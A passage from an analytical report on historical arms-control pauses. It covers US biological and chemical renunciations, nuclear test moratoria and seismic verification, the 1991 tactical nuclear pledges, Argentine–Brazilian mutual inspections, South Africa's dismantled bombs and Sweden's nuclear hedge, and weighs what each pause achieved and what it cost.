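The scientists and generals who wanted the programme probably got it by pointing to a real weakness in Soviet biology and an imaginary American threat. They only had to make the leaders doubt Nixon enough that refusing the money looked risky. The leaders also had good reason to think they could keep such a programme secret, and they may have seen an advantage in being the only ones to have it. That advantage would grow the more completely the Americans gave up the weapons. Sakharov thought something similar would have happened if the United States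 had renounced the hydrogen bomb.

### Chemical weapons

The United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987. Wright calls this an unofficial moratorium. Nixon had promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. The country kept roughly 30,000 tonnes of chemical agents and continued research, though the research budget fell to a post-war low in 1975. A Soviet planner in 1980 would have seen an American arsenal that was old and badly neglected but still enormous.

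The Soviet Union did not follow. During the 1970s and 1980s its chemists secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Outsiders learned of them in the early 1990s, mainly from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme whom the Russian authorities arrested for talking about it. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok agent to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury.

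It is hard to say how far the Soviet chemists were reacting to the United States. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, said later that the Soviet military regarded chemical weapons as secondary but could not accept American superiority, and so matched everything the Americans had. That would explain a large Soviet stockpile, but not why the Soviets kept developing new agents after American production had stopped, unless they believed it was continuing.

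Here too, American intelligence had given the Soviets grounds to think so. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* reports a talk in which Garthoff discussed Joseph Cassidy, an American sergeant whom the FBI offered to a Soviet naval attaché in 1959 and then ran as a double agent for two decades. Cassidy supplied false information meant to convince the Soviets that America had a large chemical programme. Garthoff said the operation may have spurred them to make deadlier chemical and biological agents, though nobody has produced a Soviet document that links the two.

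Each side deceived the other into overestimating its chemical weapons programme. According to Zilinskas, the Soviets tried to make their forces look more advanced than they were, and senior American officials came to believe that the Soviets were far ahead in chemical weapons. Defence Secretary Harold Brown expected them to use such weapons in a war even if NATO did not. That fear strengthened the case for new American weapons, and production resumed at the end of 1987 after a pause of 18 years. Eight months earlier, Gorbachev had said publicly that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons.

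### What the pauses achieved and what they cost

The table applies the four tests of success to both cases.

| Test | Biological renunciation from 1969 | Chemical production halt, 1969–1987 |
|---|---|---|
| A's own danger falls | Yes at home, but the Soviet threat grew | A little at home, as large stocks remained |
| B stops | No | No; Moscow announced an end to production only in 1987, and work on new agents continued |
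| B slows | No, it expanded | No clear sign of it |
| An agreement follows | Yes, in 1972, without inspections | Yes, in 1993, with inspections, but after American production had resumed |

The United States had stopped making and testing biological weapons, so it could no longer have the kinds of accidents that the Soviets had. The production plant at Sverdlovsk had harmed the city around it, and in the early 1970s there had been a deadly outbreak after an open-air test.

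The halt was unlikely to slow the Soviets by giving them less to copy. In 1971 they most wanted the new genetics from the West, and university biologists were publishing that openly, so an American weapons laboratory could close without delaying them.

The renunciation's effect on the agreement is harder to assess. Wright thinks it helped persuade Moscow to accept a separate biological treaty, as do Bidgood and Revill, and American diplomats noticed signs of a change by August 1970. But Moscow also wanted better relations with Washington, for economic reasons and because of its quarrel with China, and it gave up little by signing a treaty without inspections. The chemical treaty took far longer, partly because governments insisted on inspections. By 1979 American and Soviet negotiators had broadly agreed on its scope and on visits to sites, but they did not finish the work until after the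 Cold War.

The biological convention made a secret Soviet programme illegal from 1975, which a unilateral pledge could not have done. Until then, such a programme broke no Soviet promise about making or keeping the weapons. The change gave the West grounds for complaint, and it meant that Yeltsin was admitting a treaty violation when he later acknowledged the programme. It also gave the Soviets a stronger reason to hide the programme.

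On the main question, whether the rival stopped, the American renunciation failed completely, but it seems to have done the United States very little harm. Washington could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons in 1985 just as it could in 1969, and a Soviet lead in biological weapons did not weaken that threat. The pause therefore did not leave the United States without an answer to its rival's weapon, which is the usual fear about pausing. The United States also continued its biological research and remained well ahead in it.

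An American biological arsenal would not have protected anyone either. Some Soviet scientists thought their weapons were meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war. By then deterrence would already have failed, and Americans would have needed vaccines, medicines and early warning, which a biological arsenal does not provide.

The main harm was to defence. Zilinskas believes that all NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a Soviet biological attack. The United States had kept the right to do defensive research, but it didn't know what it was defending against, and it cut the programme back while the threat was growing. This weakness came more from failing to find out what the Soviets were doing than from giving up the weapons. A government can partly correct for it by spending more on defence as a precaution, although its rival may then suspect that the defensive research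 is a cover for weapons work. The judgement that the renunciation did little harm also depends on the Soviet Union never having used the weapons it built in a war.

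## Pausing what can be detected: nuclear tests

A pause in nuclear testing should be the easiest kind for A to trust without B's help, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion on the other side of the world. A Biopreparat plant, by contrast, looked like any other medicine factory, and it took a defector to explain what went on inside. The major powers have tried pausing nuclear tests three times since 1958, with very different results.

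### What an explosion gives away

An underground nuclear explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, which sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger sideways waves, which travel more slowly. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the two kinds of wave, but they cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size this way.

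Radioactive gas can show that an underground explosion was nuclear. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks in the rock. These forms decay within days or weeks, so finding them means that fission happened recently. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release them, but in different proportions. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, yet a station in northern Canada detected its xenon about two weeks later. But the gas does not always escape, and no station found any from the larger second test in 2009.

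The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects both kinds of evidence, although the treaty has never entered into force. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, says in Chernenko's interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends their data to Vienna, even though it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

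The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT. Seismic waves from smaller explosions may fade before they reach more than one or two stations. Harmless events are also far more common at that size. The world has roughly 13,000 earthquakes a year with magnitudes between 4 and 5, but more than a million between 2 and 3, in addition to blasts from mines.

A country can also weaken the signal. If a bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, the pressure has dropped by the time it reaches the walls, and less of the energy turns into seismic waves. Specialists call this decoupling. In 1966 the United States exploded a small bomb in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than if rock had tightly enclosed the bomb.

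B's test could still be detected even if B muffles it. Digging leaves heaps of rock that satellites can photograph, gas may still leak out, and a bomb that explodes with more force than predicted will also be louder than planned. B also learns less from a small explosion. An experienced state can use one to check a weapon's safety or part of how its fission trigger behaves, but not to test a complete hydrogen bomb.

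### The pause that ended in September 1961

Khrushchev announced the first halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after Soviet scientists had finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. From early November all three stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded four bombs in the Sahara in 1960 and 1961, giving the Soviet Union a pretext to resume.

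In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Moscow announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out nearly 60 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. Nobody designs that many devices in seven weeks, so Soviet laboratories had evidently kept working throughout the pause. They were free to do so, and foreign seismometers could not detect that work.

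The United States was badly prepared. It managed a small underground test after two weeks but did not begin a series in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. President Kennedy said in a speech that March that in a free society, good scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not stay on alert waiting for another country to break its word. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

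The surprise did less military harm than this suggests. The United States already had many more weapons than the Soviet Union, and it carried out 96 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. The surprise damaged the reputation of moratoria for much longer.

American scientists also kept working during the pause. From January 1960, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which fissile material released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved them because he did not regard them as weapons tests. The Soviet Union might have disagreed, but none of its instruments could have detected the experiments.

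### Nineteen months without an answer

When Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, officials in Washington remembered 1961. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again" by a pause without verification (quoted in Bidgood and Revill). Some also believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before it stopped, and President Reagan told reporters that it had no more tests to do.

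Records that became available later do not support him. The Soviet Union carried out about 10 tests in the first seven months of 1985, compared with 27 in all of 1984. It carried out 23 in 1987, after the pause ended, which suggests that it still had more to test.

Reagan's argument about the state of the two arsenals was stronger. The United States was in the middle of a modernisation programme that had begun in 1981, while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have hurt the United States more. Some American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles. They may have been right, since a Soviet paper from 1986 noted that limits on testing could restrict American work on beam weapons and weapons in space.

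The announcement made matters worse. Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan on 28 July and announced the moratorium publicly the next day, which American officials took as a sign that he wanted publicity more than an agreement. But the White House did much the same, hurrying out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada and repeating it to reporters just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

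The United States would probably have refused to join the halt even without these objections. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. That reason would have applied even if Washington had been certain that the Soviets were not testing. In the terms used earlier, the United States was in a prisoner's dilemma. Gorbachev renewed the halt several times and ended it in February 1987, after another American test.

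The later gains were in verification. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* reports that a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was stuck in the Senate because of arguments about Soviet cheating. Part of the trouble was that the warm rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the old, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. A 150-kiloton Soviet test produced a magnitude of about 6.1, which would have taken more than 400 kilotons in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada scale would have accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation when it was keeping to the limit.

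In July 1986, during the pause, American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site, with help from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Government experts began meeting in Geneva the same month and held six rounds of talks within a year. In 1988 each side exploded a bomb at its own site while the other measured it from close by. The measurements gave both sides a much better idea of how seismic magnitude related to yield.

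Gorbachev's pause deserves only part of the credit. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, nearly a year before the pause began, and the joint experiment took place after the pause had ended. But the Soviet willingness to let foreigners near a secret test site was new, and it seems less likely that a country still testing there would have allowed it.

### The halt that lasted

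The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990. According to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, it exploded eight charges in the Arctic with a total yield of 70 kilotons. A year later, in his reply to President Bush's nuclear cuts, Gorbachev promised not to test for another year. He was giving up much less than in 1985, because Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet site that August after local protests and there was little money for tests elsewhere. Yeltsin continued the halt for Russia, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

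This time the United States followed, though Congress had to force it to. In October 1992 Bush reluctantly signed a bill that stopped American tests for nine months. The bill then allowed up to 15 tests until the end of September 1996, chiefly to improve safety, and banned testing after that unless another country tested. The last US test to date was on 23 September 1992, a few days before he signed.

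The Russian halt helped the bill's supporters, because nobody could argue that the United States had to test to keep up with a rival that had stopped. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably helped them more. Gorbachev had made a similar offer in 1985 with no effect, and the main change since then was that Americans saw Moscow as less dangerous.

President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never used the 15 tests. He had said that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. When China did so that October, he ordered preparations but did not test, and he kept the halt through later Chinese and French tests until the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Clinton could wait because he could see what other countries were doing and knew it did not threaten the American lead.

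India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, so the American law no longer prevents a test, and the pause now depends on policy. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, Cleobury (2024) argues that a moratorium becomes more valuable the longer it lasts, because a government faces worse consequences for breaking one that has become an international norm. This is plausible for testing, as only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

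### What made it bearable

After 1961, American officials wanted protection against another surprise. In 1963, when the Senate considered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on keeping strong laboratories and the ability to resume the banned tests at short notice. Underground testing remained legal, so the scientists still had plenty of work, which largely solved the problem Kennedy had described.

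Because a complete halt ruled out test explosions, the United States began a large research programme in the 1990s to maintain its weapons without them. Scientists take warheads apart to look for ageing, X-ray mock-ups as they implode, and run computer models that they check against data from old tests. They also carry out subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons still work.

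So far they have always been satisfied. In May 2026, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate that they had certified the stockpile again. Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, said the agency carries out more than 1,000 non-explosive tests a year.

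The second hedge is readiness to test again, which a presidential directive still requires of the United States. The idea has political support. In Defense Daily's *Sen. Fischer Says ‘Listen To The Scientists’*, Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces, expresses faith in the laboratories' models but says it is "always good to be ready".

| Pausing party | Time needed to test again |
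|---|---|
| United States, 1961 | Two weeks underground, almost eight months in the atmosphere |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | About three weeks after the American test of 3 February |
| United States in recent official plans | Some months for a simple test, two to three years for one with full instruments |

The United States has less to lose by waiting than it did in 1961, even though the present figure looks alarming next to the others. It has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 tests, compared with about 45 for China, and the halt preserves that advantage. The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and could catch up. A halt favors the country that already knows the most, which partly explains why the United States has found this one so easy to keep.

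Rivals can also see both hedges. Subcritical experiments and preparations for a real test both need tunnels, cables and diagnostic equipment at the old test sites. American analysts see new digging at the Chinese and Russian sites and wonder what it is for, and Chinese and Russian analysts presumably wonder the same about Nevada.

### The tremor of June 2020

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball says that the five main nuclear powers all take this "zero-yield" standard to prohibit any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. An explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT would break the ban but be far too small for the CTBTO's network to detect. American accusations concern tests of this kind. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to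 the zero-yield standard. American officials have since accused Russia and China of secret explosive tests, which both deny.

The most specific charge is against China. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, on 22 June 2020. According to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, he thought the signal was inconsistent with mining or an earthquake. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another senior official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of decoupling the explosion to hide it. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said Washington wanted an excuse to test.

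The CTBTO confirmed that its Kazakh station, more than 700 km from Lop Nor, had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Floyd said that these data alone could not establish the cause, which leaves open whether China conducted a test and whether the United States has better evidence that it keeps secret.

Rough arithmetic shows how little the tremor reveals. For an explosion of Y kilotons packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use

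magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT, which a mining company could easily set off. If China had muffled an explosion as thoroughly as the Americans did in Mississippi, the same tremor could have come from several hundred tonnes, perhaps a kiloton. The formula is based on much larger explosions, so neither figure is reliable.

The claim that the alleged test was muffled makes the accusation harder to check. Muffling would explain the weak signal, but almost any small tremor near Lop Nor could equally be interpreted as a muffled test. Iraq's reputation for concealment had caused the same problem.

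Better measurements may help with future cases. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) links the experiment to the kind of muffled test that China allegedly carried out. In November some 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia. Inspectors at Lop Nor could look for gas and other traces, but the CTBTO can't send them until the treaty enters into force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so Washington is partly responsible for lacking the inspectors it needs.

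American policy has been confusing since October 2025, when President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department does this work, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. In March 2026, DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions, and he called the disadvantage of not testing "intolerable". Less than two months later, Wright told the Senate that there was no technical need to test, though the president might have other reasons. Both officials can be right only if the disadvantage is mainly political or concerns new weapons rather than existing ones.

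Yeaw still sided with DiNanno at a later military conference. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that he cited the suspected Chinese tests as a justification for preparing to resume testing. The United States had not carried out an explosive test by late November 2026. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, it said it would not test as long as the United States refrained. Russian representative Mikhail Ulyanov urged the nuclear states in November 2026 to keep their voluntary moratoria, but said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests. Four days later, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

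### What partial visibility buys

B may carry out tiny experiments in secret, and perhaps some muffled ones, but it can't run a series like that of 1961 without everyone knowing within hours. The risk of detection seriously restricts a country that wants to prove a new hydrogen bomb, but hardly restricts one that wants to design a bomb in secret and wait.

A's warning may therefore come late, and its value depends on A's hedge. The United States detected the Soviet resumption promptly in 1961 but still took months to respond in full. Mounting a fully instrumented test would take it longer today than it did then, but it has a reliable stockpile and more test data than anyone else, so it would have time to respond after a rival's first few tests. A party without such a lead would need to be able to restart much faster.

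Because of the ceiling, governments also argue only about possible small tests, such as a tremor that a quarry could have caused, and not about whether China has tested a megaton weapon since 1996. Before A treats such a tremor as a reason to resume testing, it should ask what B could have gained from a test that small. China might learn more from a few low-yield explosions than the United States would, since China has tested so much less, but they would not by themselves give it a decisive advantage.

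More sensitive seismometers would reduce the size of the explosions B could hide, but not to zero. To check the smallest experiments, A needs B's permission to monitor them up close. A radiation detector beside the experiment could show whether a chain reaction had taken place, which a seismometer 700 km away cannot do for an explosion of a few kilograms. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then headed the NNSA, offered to explore letting rivals bring such detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that Chinese officials raised the idea of exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories in 2026, and that Washington would be willing to discuss test sites as well. The talks are informal and may not lead to any visits.

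## Restraint that rivals matched, and programmes that were given up

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but they can't count nuclear artillery shells in a locked bunker. Even so, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date began with a pledge about short-range warheads, made without a treaty or inspectors.

### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He took the strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. He said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but he listed the matching steps he hoped it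 would take.

Gorbachev already knew what Bush would announce. According to Bidgood and Revill, the senior American diplomat in Moscow briefed him that day, apparently leaving a written summary, and Bush then telephoned him. Bush also called the main NATO allies and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. The Congressional Research Service report *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* says that the administration did not consult Soviet leaders before the announcement. The two accounts are compatible, because Bush told Gorbachev his plans but did not negotiate over them.

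Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The expected savings may have helped. That October, a Soviet official estimated that the country's own cuts would save 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget.

Gorbachev replied on television on 5 October, after telephoning Bush. He said the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, its nuclear mines and its warheads for tactical missiles. It would remove tactical weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines and put them in central stores, along with the warheads of its air defence missiles. Bush had asked him to stand down some of his strategic missiles, and he took 503 of them off alert. He did not do everything Bush had asked, but he added steps of his own, such as a one-year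 halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Yeltsin exchanged another round of pledges the following January.

The United States withdrew its weapons quickly, bringing home those based on land and removing those on its ships by mid-1992. The Congressional Research Service counts about 2,150 warheads withdrawn from land-based systems, 1,300 of them artillery shells, and about 500 weapons from ships and submarines. NATO also decided to halve its stock of bombs for aircraft in Europe, which removed another 700. Dismantling the warheads took most of the decade because only one plant, in Texas, could do it.

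The Soviet side had much more to withdraw. Many analysts think it had over 20,000 tactical weapons at nearly 600 bases in 1991. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, says the two countries together took perhaps 17,000 out of service. That figure must be rough, because nobody outside the Soviet Union had counted its weapons beforehand.

### Why nobody needed inspectors at first

These pledges were unconditional, so neither side faced a penalty for cheating, and the deterrence condition set out earlier could not be met. This hardly mattered in 1991 because there was so little to gain by cheating. The American weapons were meant to stop Soviet armies in central Europe, and those armies were going home. Many of the land-based weapons had ranges under 300 miles and could no longer reach them. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, told NATO's secretary general that one of the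 missiles Bush was cancelling was "a terrible program". But Defence Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff thought that tactical weapons abroad were essential for reassuring allies.

Bush also had an urgent reason to act alone. In August a group of Soviet hardliners had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and for about three days it was unclear who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush wanted the warheads in fewer and safer places before the country broke up, and a treaty would have taken years. If the Soviet government had hidden a few hundred shells in a remote depot, he would have worried mainly that somebody might steal them.

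The American pledge very probably set the timing and form of the Soviet cuts, since the Soviet list closely followed the American one and came about a week later. It is less clear that the pledge caused them. Gorbachev had been reducing weapons production since 1989, his government was running out of money, and it had as much reason as Washington to worry about stray warheads. In 1991 both sides were getting rid of weapons that had become a burden, whereas when Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, he was asking the United States to give up something it still wanted.

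### The missing definitions

The lack of verification mattered more as relations worsened. Both governments had made their pledges in speeches, and neither ever defined what it meant by eliminating a weapon or withdrawing it to a central store. In 1992 Yeltsin had promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for land-based tactical missiles, but only a third to a half of most other kinds of tactical nuclear weapons. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say Russia would keep all of these promises. Meanwhile, Russian officers spoke openly about training with nuclear weapons for ground forces, and Russia introduced the Iskander, a new short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead.

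Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and put the rest in central storage. In 2020 the United States judged that Russia was still keeping some of its promises but no longer felt bound by the one about ground forces. But according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department found in a later report that Russia was complying with its 1991–92 obligations. Either the American government changed its mind or it was applying a different standard. Because there was no agreed text to measure Russian conduct against, no one could show that it was wrong to do either.

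Even on the pessimistic reading, most of the reduction lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an American admiral's statement in March 2026 that Russia had up to 2,000 warheads for such weapons, as well as an outside estimate of 1,477. Either figure is about a tenth or less of the number in 1991. Some of the old warheads would have worn out anyway, but Russia could have replaced them and for the most part did not. The report also cites a 2026 State Department finding that there was no sign yet of a large increase.

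### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil and Argentina had a harder problem in the early 1980s. Each was secretly learning to enrich uranium, and the technology they would have to give up was not obsolete.

Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, and their armed forces had long planned for war with each other. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, because both thought it unfair to countries without the bomb. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany, under international inspection. Argentina, which was ahead in most nuclear work, began building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978. At about the same time Brazil started a programme without inspectors, which Brazilians later called the parallel programme. The navy worked on centrifuges,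 officially to make fuel for submarines, while the army and air force pursued other routes. The air force also dug a shaft suitable for a nuclear test, about 300 metres deep, at Cachimbo in the Amazon.

Historians have found no order from either government to build a bomb. But an enrichment plant without inspectors gives a country the option to build one, and a neighbour that discovered such a plant could reasonably have assumed it was meant for weapons.

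Relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve before either side revealed anything. In 1979 the two governments, together with Paraguay, settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and Brazil stayed neutral but friendly to Argentina when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its president, Reynaldo Bignone, wrote to his Brazilian counterpart. The elected government of Raúl Alfonsín took office a few weeks after the announcement.

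The next steps were slow. Argentina suggested mutual inspections, but Brazil, where civilians took over in 1985, would not agree to them. In November of that year Alfonsín and the new Brazilian president, José Sarney, met at the border and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, one of Argentina's most sensitive sites. That September Brazil announced that it too had mastered enrichment, and Sarney had told Alfonsín beforehand. In April 1988 Alfonsín attended the opening of the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar, near São Paulo, and later that year Sarney saw an Argentine plant for separating plutonium.

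The presidents brought technical staff, who could judge what they saw better than a head of state could. But the visits were by invitation and could not show what else a country had, and Brazil's disclosure was incomplete. In 1986 a newspaper had reported the shaft at Cachimbo, but the government denied that the shaft had a nuclear purpose until September 1990, when Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to the site and threw a shovelful of lime into the hole.

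Two months later Collor and the Argentine president, Carlos Menem, renounced nuclear explosives of every kind and agreed to a common system for accounting for nuclear material. A treaty in July 1991 created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. ABACC borrows inspectors from the two national authorities and sends them to plants in the other country. In December the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement that also brought in the IAEA. The agreement took effect in 1994.

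### What disclosure told each side

Disclosing a secret plant was better evidence of restraint than a promise not to build the bomb, because a country racing for a bomb would have had good reason to keep the plant hidden. If Argentina and Brazil had instead exchanged promises in 1983, each could have made one without giving anything up, since each had a secret programme that the other partly suspected. A country that made such a promise would also have looked like a liar when its plant came to light.

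An example with invented numbers shows why opening a secret plant is stronger evidence of restraint than a peaceful promise. Suppose Argentina thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Brazil is racing. If Brazil would make a peaceful promise 80 per cent of the time if it were racing and 90 per cent of the time if it were not, hearing the promise lowers the probability of a race only from 50 to 47 per cent. If Brazil would open its secret plant 10 per cent of the time if it were racing and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, a visit lowers the probability from 50 to 14 per cent.

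The second figure depends on how much disclosure would hurt the racer, and a racer with another, hidden plant would lose much less. Argentina could not rule out such a plant in 1988, and the shaft at Cachimbo suggests that suspicion would have been justified. The visits made each side confident enough to accept regular inspections, which then covered what the visits could not, at least for declared material.

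Disclosure was also less risky here than it would be in many rivalries. Neither country thought that the other would bomb a plant after seeing it, and an Argentine engineer at Aramar learned little about the Brazilian army. Commercial and naval secrets were more of a problem, so Brazil put its centrifuges behind panels. Inspectors could still measure the uranium that went in and came out. When the IAEA wanted a better view at another Brazilian plant in 2004, the two sides argued for months before accepting a compromise.

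Neither side had to stop its research, but both gave up the freedom to do it unobserved. Brazil still enriches uranium and is still working on a nuclear submarine, and Argentina later revived Pilcaniyeu after letting it fall idle. For A and B, this bargain differs from a moratorium and may be easier, provided that the dangerous step comes well after the step inspectors can watch. Enriching uranium for a reactor is not itself a catastrophe, but if the research itself were dangerous, openness would reduce the fear of a rival without removing the main risk.

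Both countries also had reasons to form a joint front. Foreign suppliers were refusing to sell them technology, and both were deep in debt and wanted more trade with each other. The new civilian presidents were anxious to get control of their own military programmes, and an agreement with the neighbour gave them a reason to do so. Because there were so many motives to cooperate, it is hard to know whether disclosure alone would have been enough between rivals who still expected a war.

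### South Africa's empty bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. By 1989 it had six finished bombs and part of a seventh, all of a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. President F. W. de Klerk closed the plant that made the uranium and ordered the bombs dismantled in February 1990. Workers removed the uranium and melted it down, and officials shredded most of the weapon designs and policy papers. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after the work was essentially complete, and did not disclose the bombs until de Klerk told parliament in March 1993.

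IAEA inspectors had therefore been checking South Africa's nuclear material since late 1991 without knowing officially what it had been for. Their task was to establish that the country had declared all of it. They could not weigh uranium that someone had hidden, so they worked backwards from what the plant must have made. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and divides it into a product rich in the useful form, uranium-235, and a much larger amount of waste. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so

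product = feed − waste,

with each term measured in kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors who know how much went in and how much is left in the waste can calculate how much enriched uranium should exist.

A small error in measuring a plant's waste can cause a large error in the estimate of its product. Suppose a plant has left 500 tonnes of waste and inspectors misjudge its uranium-235 content by one hundredth of a percentage point. Their estimate is then off by 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about as much as one South African bomb contained. The first calculations for South Africa showed an apparent gap. Inspectors went through years of daily operating records, interviewed the people who had kept them, and concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. After de Klerk's speech, weapons experts joined the team, saw the workshops where the bombs had been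 made, and watched South Africa fill in its two test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret in the summer of 1991, and it was still trying to prove this when the Americans invaded. South Africa could make a stronger case because its plant records had survived, though its bomb designs had not, and its government let inspectors go wherever they asked. The people judging its claims also wanted to believe them. An inspector who distrusted de Klerk as much as Washington distrusted Saddam Hussein could have kept asking for a long time about the shredded papers, the two years of silence about the bombs and the margin of error.

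### Sweden's slow exit

Sweden considered building nuclear weapons but never did. Its defence research institute began studying them in 1945, and by the late 1950s the military leadership wanted about a hundred to use against a Soviet landing. The governing Social Democrats were split, and in 1958 they postponed the decision and allowed only "protection research" into how to defend the country against nuclear attack.

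Such research needed a fairly good understanding of how the bombs worked, so the institute continued to study weapon physics and experiment with plutonium. Politicians called the policy "freedom of action". In this report's terms it was a hedge, and a rather ambiguous one, because research on surviving a bomb differed from research on making one largely in what the researchers intended. The American 1969 directive on biological research had the same weakness.

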